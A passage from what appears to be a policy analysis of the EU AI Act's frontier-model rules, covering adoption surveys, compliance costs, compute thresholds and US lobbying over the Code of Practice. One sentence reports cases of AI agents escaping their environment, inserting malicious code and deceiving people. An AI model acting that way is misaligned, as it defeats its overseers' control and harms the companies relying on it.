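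AI adoption jumped again in Germany and Finland in 2026. In Germany, it rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points, and a rate of 83% among companies with at least 100 employees. Much of this use may be shallow. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) describes a Commission survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or software that helps manage staff. Most of those users called their use limited and experimental.

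The trust argument doesn't easily explain this rise. EU adoption more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, mostly before the duties on model providers began to apply in August 2025. Byrne and colleagues link the growth to generative tools such as ChatGPT, which made it much easier for companies to start using AI. Adoption might have risen even faster if companies had trusted the tools more, but many clearly didn't wait for proof of reliability.

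There is better support for the final step, from adoption to productivity. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found that AI adoption and labour productivity were positively related, especially for image recognition and process automation. She used a fixed-effects regression, which removes the influence of differences that stay constant over time. Decastro and Bransden cite research in which successful adopters were over 4% more productive than comparable companies that did not use AI. Neither result proves that AI raised productivity, since a company that is already doing well can more easily afford new tools. Image recognition also often relies on specialised models, which the systemic-risk rules do not cover.

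### Why companies hold back

The second step, that doubts about reliability and liability hold companies back, is harder to support. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, breaks down Eurostat's 2025 answers for medium-sized and large companies:

| Reason for not using AI | 50–249 employees | Over 250 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
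| Concerns about violating privacy and data protection | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Missing or poor data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Ethical considerations | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| AI is not useful to the company | 2.1% | 1.6% |

The percentages look small because of how Eurostat calculates them. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), explains that the reasons come from companies that considered using AI and decided against it, which were 11.1% of all EU companies with at least ten employees in 2025. About 70% of that group lacked expertise, which is about 8% of all companies. The official statistics include both figures, so people on either side of an argument can cite the one that better supports their case.

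The same numbers imply that nearly 70% of EU companies neither used AI nor had seriously considered it. Those companies never got as far as worrying about liability. A safety certificate would not help much with the problem Decastro and Bransden found, which is that many organisations, especially smaller ones, struggle to see how AI would be useful in their work.

Among companies that did consider AI, the figures give the trust argument some support. Legal uncertainty ranks above cost, and it could include doubt about who pays for an AI system's mistakes. But the survey's list of answers doesn't include unreliable tools, so it can't show how common that complaint is. The lack of expertise could also be partly a problem of trust, because a company without specialists can't test a model itself and relies more on someone else's judgement. Still, companies need most of this expertise to choose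 uses, change how people work and check results, and an evaluator's certificate can't provide it.

Surveys that ask about trust directly are more favourable to this argument. Deloitte's *Trust in generative AI in Europe* surveyed 30,252 people in 11 European countries in the summer of 2024. Among those who had used generative AI, 53% believed that adoption would increase if their government properly regulated the technology. Among those who knew of it but had not used it, 33% thought its results were reliable, compared with 57% of users.

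The 53% is the most useful figure for advocates, but it needs careful interpretation. Respondents were predicting what other people would do, and the word "properly" makes the statement easy to agree with. They were also answering about regulation in general, no later than two weeks after the AI Act entered into force, so few can have had the duties on frontier models in mind. People's behaviour at work suggests less caution. Half of those who used generative AI for their jobs used free public tools, which often lack the safeguards of tools an employer has checked.

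Trust can also be too high. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact* (2025) describes a survey in which 78% of organisations claimed to trust AI fully, but only 40% had safeguards that would justify this. Some organisations underused reliable systems, but more placed strong trust in unproven ones. Accurate evidence about reliability might lead such organisations to use less AI, at least for a while. That could be a good outcome, but it is the opposite of the faster adoption that the argument's supporters promise.

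None of these surveys separates trust in a product from regulation of the underlying model. An experiment could do so by offering companies the same product and telling only half of them that the model's provider had met its duties under Article 55. If that made no difference to sales, the third step would be doubtful even if the rest of the argument were true.

### What the systemic-risk rules offer a buyer

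Frontier-risk rules may well make only a small difference to adoption. An insurance company that wants a model to read claims needs to know how often the model will misread a date or invent a clause, and whether it can cope with badly scanned forms. The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals mainly with far rarer and more severe dangers. Even if a provider proved that its model would never help anyone make nerve gas, the company still would not know how well the model reads claims.

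Buyers may not see the evidence, because providers send their safety reports to the AI Office. The duty to inform downstream companies is in Article 53, so it would remain if lawmakers repealed Article 55. The trust argument therefore supports the first tier of the model rules (Article 53) better than the second (Article 55), which safety advocates most want to protect.

The rules on high-risk systems are also closer to what the public worries about. Deloitte found that 64% of users would trust generative AI to help them with tasks such as tax returns or benefits claims, but only 50% would trust a government department that used it to decide who was eligible for welfare. The AI Act classes that second use as high-risk. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, so the part of the Act that is arguably most likely to build everyday trust will apply later than the duties on frontier models.

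Preventing rare disasters and ensuring everyday reliability are more closely related for AI agents. According to Uuk, Virkkunen mentioned cases from the summer of 2026 in which agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. Safety researchers test for such behaviour because it could lead to a loss of control. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts has reason to want the same tests, because it needs the agent to be reliable.

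Cybersecurity is another partial overlap between what the rules require and what builds users' trust. When Deloitte asked users what would make them trust AI more, 66% chose the confidentiality and security of data, more than chose a record of accuracy. Article 55 requires providers to secure their models, which is different from protecting customers' files, but a provider that can keep spies out of its servers is probably better at both.

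### Whether regulation causes the hesitation

Critics can use the same surveys to argue that regulation is the problem. After a lack of expertise, the two most common obstacles are unclear legal consequences and the fear of breaking privacy rules, and without the rules there would be less to fear. Deloitte separately surveyed 705 senior leaders in six European countries and found that 34% saw complying with regulations as a barrier to using generative AI, twice as many as blamed cultural resistance among employees. Decastro and Bransden argue that uncertainty about the rules can make organisations delay AI even if the danger is only perceived. Their point is reasonable, although Google, which is subject to the rules, paid for their study. Byrne and colleagues, who are sympathetic to trustworthy AI, also accept that regulation raises costs and may slow experiments.

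One answer is that the surveys are mostly about other rules. Worries about personal data concern the GDPR, and a company that uses a chatbot has no duties under Article 55. Another is that companies complain about unclear law more than strict law. Removing the AI Act would not settle who pays when an AI system gives bad advice, because ordinary liability law would still apply. Delay can also make uncertainty worse. Technopolis Group reports that some people objected to postponing the high-risk rules for this reason, out of concern for companies that had already started to prepare. Nemitz and Oueslati also cited Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who had argued that Europe's main problems were fragmented markets and a lack of adoption, and that regulation mattered less. Citing Mensch is awkward, though, because he was among those who asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

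The recent adoption figures also count against the strongest form of the criticism. German and Finnish companies adopted AI rapidly in the year when the duties on model providers began to apply, so the duties clearly did not stop adoption, although it could have grown even faster without them.

These answers are also a problem for the trust argument. If most companies barely notice the systemic-risk rules, the rules can neither discourage nor reassure them. Advocates can reply that the rules work indirectly, since a downstream company that never reads Article 55 might still benefit if an insurer or evaluator relied on it.

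The rules could also help adoption by preventing a disaster that would turn the public against AI. The Centre for Future Generations drew a comparison with nuclear power, noting that nuclear electricity production grew by about a quarter each year from 1965 to 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, but by only about 1% a year from 1986, the year of Chernobyl, to 2023. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the accidents, because a new industry grows quickly from a small base and nuclear plants became much more expensive to build. But this version of the argument fits the systemic-risk rules best, because it depends on the severe harms they address and can be true even if buyers have never heard of the rules.

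## The argument that the duties are light and fall on a few firms

Besides promising benefits such as trust, safety advocates made a more modest case, which was that the systemic-risk rules cost Europe very little. They combined three claims:

- The rules cover few firms.
- Those firms already do most of what the rules require.
- If the duties on model providers became weaker, more of the work would fall on the smaller companies that build products on their models.

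Together these claims can answer the competitiveness objection without any mention of catastrophe. An official who wants to help European start-ups gains little by repealing a rule that doesn't apply to them. The evidence is good on how few firms the rules cover and mixed on what those firms already do. It is weakest on the shift of burdens, at least for the severe risks that most concern safety advocates.

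### The letters of June and July 2025

All three claims appeared in the weeks before the model duties began to apply in August 2025, while experts were finishing the Code of Practice. On 25 June, more than 40 academics and organisations, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, wrote to Commission President von der Leyen. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that the letter called the Code proportionate because most obligations would apply to between five and fifteen companies and overlapped with existing industry practice. *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), quotes the warning that weaker rules would shift "the burden of AI Act compliance to startups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises).

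The signatories wanted the Code to demand a lot from the few companies it covered, which it could do at little cost to the European economy. They asked for mandatory third-party testing of models with systemic risk, so that commercial pressure for a quick release would not distort the results. They also wanted a procedure for emergency amendments and 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, which had just over 40 in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. With 5 to 15 companies to supervise, 100 staff would mean roughly 7 to 20 officials for each.

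Two letters from business made the opposite case within eight days. On 30 June, dozens of start-ups and investors asked the EU to pause the Act's rollout. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) lists the AI video company Synthesia, the coding company Lovable and the investor Harry Stebbings among the signatories. They wanted a workable plan instead of "a rushed ticking time bomb". MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reports a request for a pause until the law was clear, which pointed to delays in the Code.

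The "clock-stop" letter followed on 3 July and asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. Besides Mistral, the signatories included senior leaders from Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes their complaint about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". The Commission refused, and its spokesperson said there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

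*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) answered both letters on 10 July, hours before the Commission released the final Code. Laura Caroli had warned earlier that year against a Code written "against" companies, so her support was hard to dismiss as hostility to industry. She and Risto Uuk of FLI wrote that the strictest rules would affect "only a handful of companies", many of which already followed similar voluntary commitments. They also pointed out that the duties themselves were in Articles 53 and 55, which companies had been able to read for a year.

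This only partly answered the complaint about uncertainty. Article 55 does not spell out its key terms, so a company could know its duties but not how to meet them. But the Code supplied many of the missing details the same day. Most of the signatories were also unlikely to need those details, because they did not train models large enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules.

### How many models and firms the rules cover

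A developer can estimate its position with a short calculation. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware used and one from the model's architecture. For most language models, the second comes down to this formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

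Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. This is above the threshold of 10^25, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The example resembles Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a hundredth of the threshold and also below the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

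Many European companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. To reach it, a company would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. Training it on a billion tokens of the company's own documents would take one five-thousandth of that compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large model would also stay far below the systemic-risk threshold.

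Epoch AI's list contains 33 models that probably exceed 10^25 operations, from 12 developers:

| Home of developer | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu | 4 |
| Europe | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) still cited the same 12 developers in September 2026. The newest models on that list came out around May 2025, so the current number of models is surely higher. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it could not confidently place below the threshold. But the list covers models worldwide, while the Act applies only to those on the EU market. Many of the estimates are rough because developers often don't disclose how much compute they use.

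The claim that the duties fall on a few firms therefore holds for the systemic-risk rules, especially in Europe, which has one known developer covered by them. It does not hold for the lighter duties in Article 53. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations. Caroli and Uuk limited their claim to the strictest rules, but a reader could easily take "a handful of companies" to refer to the model rules as a whole.

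Critics can also object that the rules cover so few firms. Tanya Nagrath of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs. She argued that Chinese companies escape most of them because they have few European customers: Chinese chatbots receive only 0.03% of Europe's chatbot traffic. The threshold does not depend on nationality, and seven of the 12 developers are American because American companies train most of the largest models. Still, because the rules mainly affect foreign firms, they are harder to defend in Washington, even if a Brussels official may find them easier to accept.

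### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate comes from an organisation that wanted strict rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated what it would cost to comply with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for these models. The memo assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries. It added an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system, then compared the total with the investment needed to build the model:

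| Training compute | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | about €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | about €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are so small partly because "total investment" includes buying chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. The cost of the training run alone is a stricter basis for comparison. The European Commission has put it at tens of millions of euros for a model at the threshold, so €1 million would be 5% of a €20 million run or 2% of a €50 million one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4, which makes the share between 2% and 3%. That is about ten times The Future Society's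 figure, but still a small part of the training cost.

The Future Society called its estimate an upper bound because Article 28b was the strictest text under negotiation, but the estimate isn't an upper bound for the rules that lawmakers adopted. It leaves out the cost of protecting model weights, reporting incidents and adding safeguards when a test finds a problem. It also assumes that developers already have teams that test their models for dangers, and counts only the extra work. The low figure therefore depends partly on the claim that firms already do most of what the law requires.

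Delay could cost far more than staff. If a developer has invested €2 billion in a model and pays 10% a year for its capital, each month of waiting costs about €17 million, roughly twelve times the compliance cost in the table. The rules need not delay a release, since a provider can test a model while preparing to launch it. But the Code does require a provider to hold back a model whose risks are too high. This requirement could be expensive, but it is also the one that would do the most good.

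Opponents have offered less precise figures. In its *Call for Evidence* (2025), submitted to the Commission that October, Meta asked for the complete removal of the rules on general-purpose models. It warned that the systems needed to record training compute could cost millions of euros for a single advanced model. Meta fairly pointed out that the Commission's original impact assessment did not cover these rules, because lawmakers added them later. But its estimate is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which let a provider calculate compute from a model's architecture and, as Meta itself noted, allow a 30% margin of error. A developer knows how many parameters its model has and roughly how many tokens it used. The calculation is harder when training has many stages or uses other companies' models, but millions of euros seems a lot for an estimate with that much tolerance. Even €5 million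 would be 0.5% of the cost of a billion-euro training run.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that companies habitually "complain, then comply". Google, for example, first said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from search results, and now handles hundreds of thousands a year. Carmakers objected to stricter emission limits and then met them. These examples are a reason to be cautious about cost forecasts from companies that oppose a law, though two examples chosen to make a point don't establish a general rule.

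Some much larger figures in the debate concern other parts of the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17% to development costs. These figures appear to come from studies of high-risk systems from 2021, when the proposed Act had no rules for general-purpose models. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office estimated that compliance for a high-risk system costs about $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year afterwards. These costs can be serious for a small company, but they don't show that the duties on frontier models are heavy.

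Nagrath's main concern was fines. She gave the maximum as 7% of worldwide turnover, but for providers of general-purpose models it is 3%. Even 3% can be a large share of a diversified company's AI revenue. She put Microsoft's annual revenue at $281.7 billion and its projected AI revenue at $13 billion, so a 3% fine would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the AI revenue. The fine is a poor measure of the burden because a company can avoid it by complying. But a company that is unsure what the law requires has reason to do more than necessary to avoid such a fine, and no estimate of compliance costs includes that extra work.

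### Whether the firms already do the work

Caroli and Uuk had two main pieces of evidence that firms already did much of what the rules require. Many of the companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks and followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had also acknowledged that the Code largely corresponded to the industry's best practices. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* described the Code a little more cautiously, as formalising "some existing industry practices".

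However, a company's promises are weaker evidence than what it does. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. This apparently broke the company's Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had tested the model before release. That may well be true, but outsiders could not check the results.

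The letter of 25 June said that the obligations overlapped with existing practice, but it also warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", which was evidence against that claim. Uuk's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, also found gaps in July. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to rebuild "lost safety team capacity" and Google DeepMind to publish test results for models without their safeguards.

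The situation was worse a year later, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It described an assessment of nine companies that found preventing a loss of control to be the industry's weakest area. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer the survey. Axios also noted that the institute behind the assessment has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so the grades are not neutral. But safety advocates who cite such assessments as proof of danger can hardly also say that companies already do nearly everything the law requires.

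The two positions are compatible if the argument is about the best companies. A law that makes their existing practices the minimum costs them little, though companies that lag behind would have to spend more. On this view, the law is still useful because voluntary promises don't last, and it stops the leaders from dropping a practice when competition becomes fiercer. But the benefit comes from making some companies do work they would otherwise skip, so the rules can't be both useful and free for everyone.

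Developers' comments show where the Code went beyond their practice. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers accepted that they should evaluate their models continually. They objected to repeating evaluations every six months, whether or not the model had changed, and to checking twice a year that they were following their own safety frameworks. They also called giving outside evaluators deeper access than ordinary customers a "red line", because it could expose trade secrets and create security problems. Most of these objections were to having to prove their work to others on a fixed schedule and in a set form.

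This helps explain how the industry's association could recognise the Code as good practice while developers called it burdensome. It also explains why safety advocates' request for mandatory outside testing mattered so much, because such testing was the part of the regime that companies were least likely to adopt on their own.

Some of these objections succeeded, and Caroli and Uuk complained that the Code was much weaker than earlier versions, but "light" is still a poor description of the final Safety and Security chapter. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* points out that, according to the chapter, assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". A provider has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Meeting these deadlines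 requires people who can investigate at any time. The cost is small relative to the budget of a company that trains frontier models, but it would be a heavy burden for almost anyone else.

### Whether weaker rules would shift the burden

The claim about smaller companies starts from the reasonable idea that when thousands of companies use the same model, it is cheaper for the provider to test it once than for every customer to test it separately. The provider also knows how it trained the model, while customers can only examine it from outside. For example, a small company that builds hiring software on a general-purpose model will have to deal with the risk that the software discriminates once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The company will have less to do if the model's provider has already tested for bias and shared the results.

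Discrimination was one of the disputed points. The CAIDP criticised the March 2025 draft of the Code for making assessments of risks to fundamental rights optional. The model providers had wanted to remove large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks, because they thought it depended mostly on how others used a model. Removing it would have left more of the problem to the companies that use the models.

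The reasoning does not extend to the gravest dangers, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. A hiring company has no legal duty to check the model behind its software for that risk. If lawmakers repealed the provider's duty to check, the work wouldn't move to the hiring company. Nobody would have to do it, and the harm would fall on the victims of any attack. That is a strong argument for the rule, but it is the old safety argument and has little to do with small companies' paperwork.

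Strict rules for providers can also create work for their customers. One measure in the second draft would have made providers use their licence terms to ensure that companies building on their models evaluated the resulting systems. The providers called this impractical and said that open-source developers could not comply. Start-ups building on the models might well have agreed, since they would have had to do the evaluations.

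Not all organisations that speak for start-ups thought start-ups would benefit from the rules. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, supported by twelve other industry groups, called for a simpler Code and said that the draft's burdensome requirements could leave Europe behind. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that the associations also worried about effects along the AI value chain, the series of companies between a model's developer and its final users. By contrast, The Future Society's 2023 memo mentioned start-ups and small companies among those who had opposed exempting general-purpose models. Small companies evidently disagree with one another, perhaps because some mainly want information from their suppliers and others mainly fear higher prices or delayed products.

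Meta argued that regulating both models and the products built on them duplicates work, and that the law should focus on products, where harm occurs. The duplication is probably real in some cases. But if lawmakers removed only the duties on models, the remaining duties would fall on the companies that build and use the products, many of them much smaller than Meta. Meta's proposal therefore supports the letter's warning about who would be responsible, although Meta also wanted to relax the high-risk rules, which would leave those companies with less work.

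The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) has since announced a channel through which downstream companies can report model providers that break the rules. The channel is probably most useful to a company whose supplier withholds the technical information that Article 53 requires, so it adds little to the case for Article 55.

### What happens as more models cross the threshold

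The number of covered models will keep growing if the threshold stays where it is. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Still more would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. The forecast is uncertain, with 61 models above 10^26 by 2030 in Epoch AI's conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

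More models need not mean many more firms, because the same developers release new ones every year. But as computing becomes cheaper, smaller developers can also reach the threshold, and their compliance costs would not fall at the same rate. The Future Society estimates that a model trained with 10^26 operations needs over 30 times as much investment as one trained with 10^24, but costs less than twice as much to bring into compliance. If a training run of 10^25 operations cost €5 million, €1 million in compliance costs would add 20%. The firms paying this might include European start-ups, which advocates currently say the rules leave alone.

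The Commission could prevent this by raising the threshold as the largest models grow. In Epoch AI's main scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run, so a threshold that rose with the largest models could still cover few firms.

A model can remain dangerous after others overtake it. Meta pointed out that efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1 can approach the reasoning performance of leading models at a fraction of the training cost. Meta used this to argue against any compute threshold, but it is also a reason to worry about a higher one. If developers learn to use less compute to build a model that can help with a biological attack, a threshold that rises every year could exempt that model just as more companies become able to make it. The Commission can still designate dangerous models below the threshold one at a time,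 but investors would find it harder to predict which ones. Safety advocates may eventually have to choose between covering only a handful of companies and covering every model capable of severe harm.

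## The argument from sovereignty and market access

Most of the firms under the systemic-risk rules are American, and in 2025 the US government took up their complaints about the Code of Practice. Supporters of the Code responded that the EU would surrender part of its right to legislate if it weakened the Code in response to US objections. They also argued that the EU is in a strong enough position to refuse, because developers want access to its single market and have to follow its rules to get it.

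Both claims draw on technological sovereignty, Europe's ability to set its own rules and avoid depending on foreign technology. The new Commission had already included "Tech Sovereignty" in Virkkunen's job title. The idea also suited safety advocates, because an official who doubts that a model could ever escape human control may still dislike a foreign government rewriting an EU document.

### American pressure in 2025

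The pressure became public on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said the Trump administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". His examples of onerous rules were the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the GDPR, but his warning was broad enough to cover the Code, whose second draft companies were then attacking.

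In February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told an audience in Brussels that the Code was "unworkable and infeasible" and that Meta would not sign it in its current form. In *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli also quote him as saying that the US government was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure the government understood what those companies experienced. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, reports that Trump signed an order the same month threatening tariffs on countries that taxed or fined large technology companies.

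The most direct intervention came in April, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the Code's third draft. The letter is not public, but *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes parts of it. The Mission complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and asked for changes "to better enable AI innovation", wording close to the Commission's own new language. A person familiar with the letter told Volpicelli and colleagues that the Mission also called the Code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole. Days before the letter became known, the EU had fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under its competition rules, which a spokesman for the US National Security Council called "economic extortion".

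The Commission's public answer was firm, as the title of Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* indicates. But it missed its 2 May deadline for the final text. An EU official told Euronews that participants had asked for more time to comment, while the technology lobby group CCIA blamed the delay on months of debate about proposals outside the scope of the Act. Neither mentioned the American letter, so its effect on the timetable is unclear. Some European governments also wanted a delay. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reported that Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson was the first EU leader to call for a pause. The August deadline stood, as Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, had insisted it would.

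By the end of July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had committed to signing the Code, and Meta had refused. The American threats continued after the model duties began to apply. On 25 August Trump wrote on his social network, without naming the AI Act, that countries with discriminatory digital taxes or rules would face substantial additional tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips.

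European lawmakers had warned against weakening the rules to placate Washington. In March, eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen about the third draft, which had made the assessment of risks to democracy and fundamental rights optional. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune that it would be "very naive" to expect such changes to satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". The American letter of April gives his prediction some support, since it attacked a draft already weaker than the previous one. That support is limited because nobody had offered the third draft to Washington as part of a deal.

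American objections also did not decide everything in the final months. Google and Microsoft had asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the list of optional risks, and the third draft did so. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice*, the version that companies received in June broadened the risk categories again to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. That was two months after the letter from the US Mission.

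### The charge that a weaker Code would serve a few American firms

Nemitz and Oueslati gave the fullest version of the sovereignty argument in their article of 30 June. They accused the Commission of putting a few American companies ahead of the roughly 1,000 participants who had worked on the text. They argued that the companies were taking advantage of the Commission's wish to look friendly to innovation, and that a diluted Code would serve the companies' profits at the expense of European citizens.

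Nemitz and Oueslati also explained why the Commission was in a weak position. Some people in the EU had started to measure the Code's success by how many large American companies signed it, which gave each company a reason to hold back its signature until the text became weaker. They added that companies could also refuse to sign to show loyalty to the US government. A civil society representative described the same problem to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so the drafters had to concede enough to get their signatures.

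Nemitz and Oueslati wanted the Commission to stop treating signatures as the goal. They pointed out that the duties were in the Act itself, and described what would happen to a company that refused to sign:

- It would still have to prove its compliance in another way, which would take much more work.
- The Commission could adopt the Code without the companies' agreement, perhaps in a stricter version, and make it the official measure of compliance.
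- If the Commission did not do that, it would have to propose other rules, as the Act requires.
- The company would run a greater risk of losing negligence cases in American courts.

Adopting the Code without the agreement of the companies that had helped write it would probably have led to a court challenge, and the AI Office could not have enforced the Code before August 2026. But the possibility of adoption mattered in the negotiations, because a company gains little by refusing to sign if the same rules will apply to it anyway.

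Two parts of their account are questionable. They cited Meta's announcement in February as proof that signing had nothing to do with the Code's content, because the text was unfinished. But Kaplan had refused to sign the Code as it then stood, so Meta could still have signed a different version. They also described the dispute as one between American companies and the European public, although European companies wanted lighter rules too. Mistral attended the workshops for model providers, and three days after their article appeared, its head signed the letter asking for a two-year pause.

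### Whether American companies had privileged access

The charge of favouritism matters to the sovereignty argument because weakening a rule after an open debate is ordinary politics, even if foreign companies took part. Corporate Europe Observatory found that model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen of those invited, nearly half, were American companies. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations did not receive the minutes. In their own meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

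The Commission rejected this criticism. Its spokesperson said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants could engage "through the same channels", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the third draft, which offered dedicated workshops to model providers and national governments. The announcement also mentioned plans for workshops with civil society and downstream companies, so the groups differed in how early and how often they met the drafters.

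Companies also complained. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, and CCIA put the providers' share at 5%. This is a fair point about the large meetings but doesn't address the separate workshops. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain interpreted the process more generously, as a compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process's openness but found it too fast and technical to follow easily.

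Nemitz and Oueslati went further, writing that leading American companies had "exclusive access" to the latest version of the text. Bertuzzi confirms that providers received a revised draft in late June but doesn't say whether anyone else did. Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation in April, before that draft was sent, so it can't show who received it. There is therefore good evidence of privileged meetings, but only incomplete evidence that the draft was exclusive to these companies.

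Another complaint was about the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaign groups would take the complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. One of the firms, Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read. There is no evidence that they changed the text to suit a client.

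Even if the companies had unfair access, not every change they wanted was necessarily a loss of sovereignty. The US Mission claimed that the Code went beyond the AI Act, while the eight lawmakers claimed that the third draft fell short of it. Both appealed to law the EU had already made. If the Mission was right about a particular measure, removing it would have respected the decision of European legislators. Keeping every rule that Washington dislikes would also let Washington determine what Europe does. The sovereignty argument is a good reason to ignore threats, but someone still has to compare the Code with the Act to decide whether a measure belongs in the Code.

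### The American restrictions of June 2026

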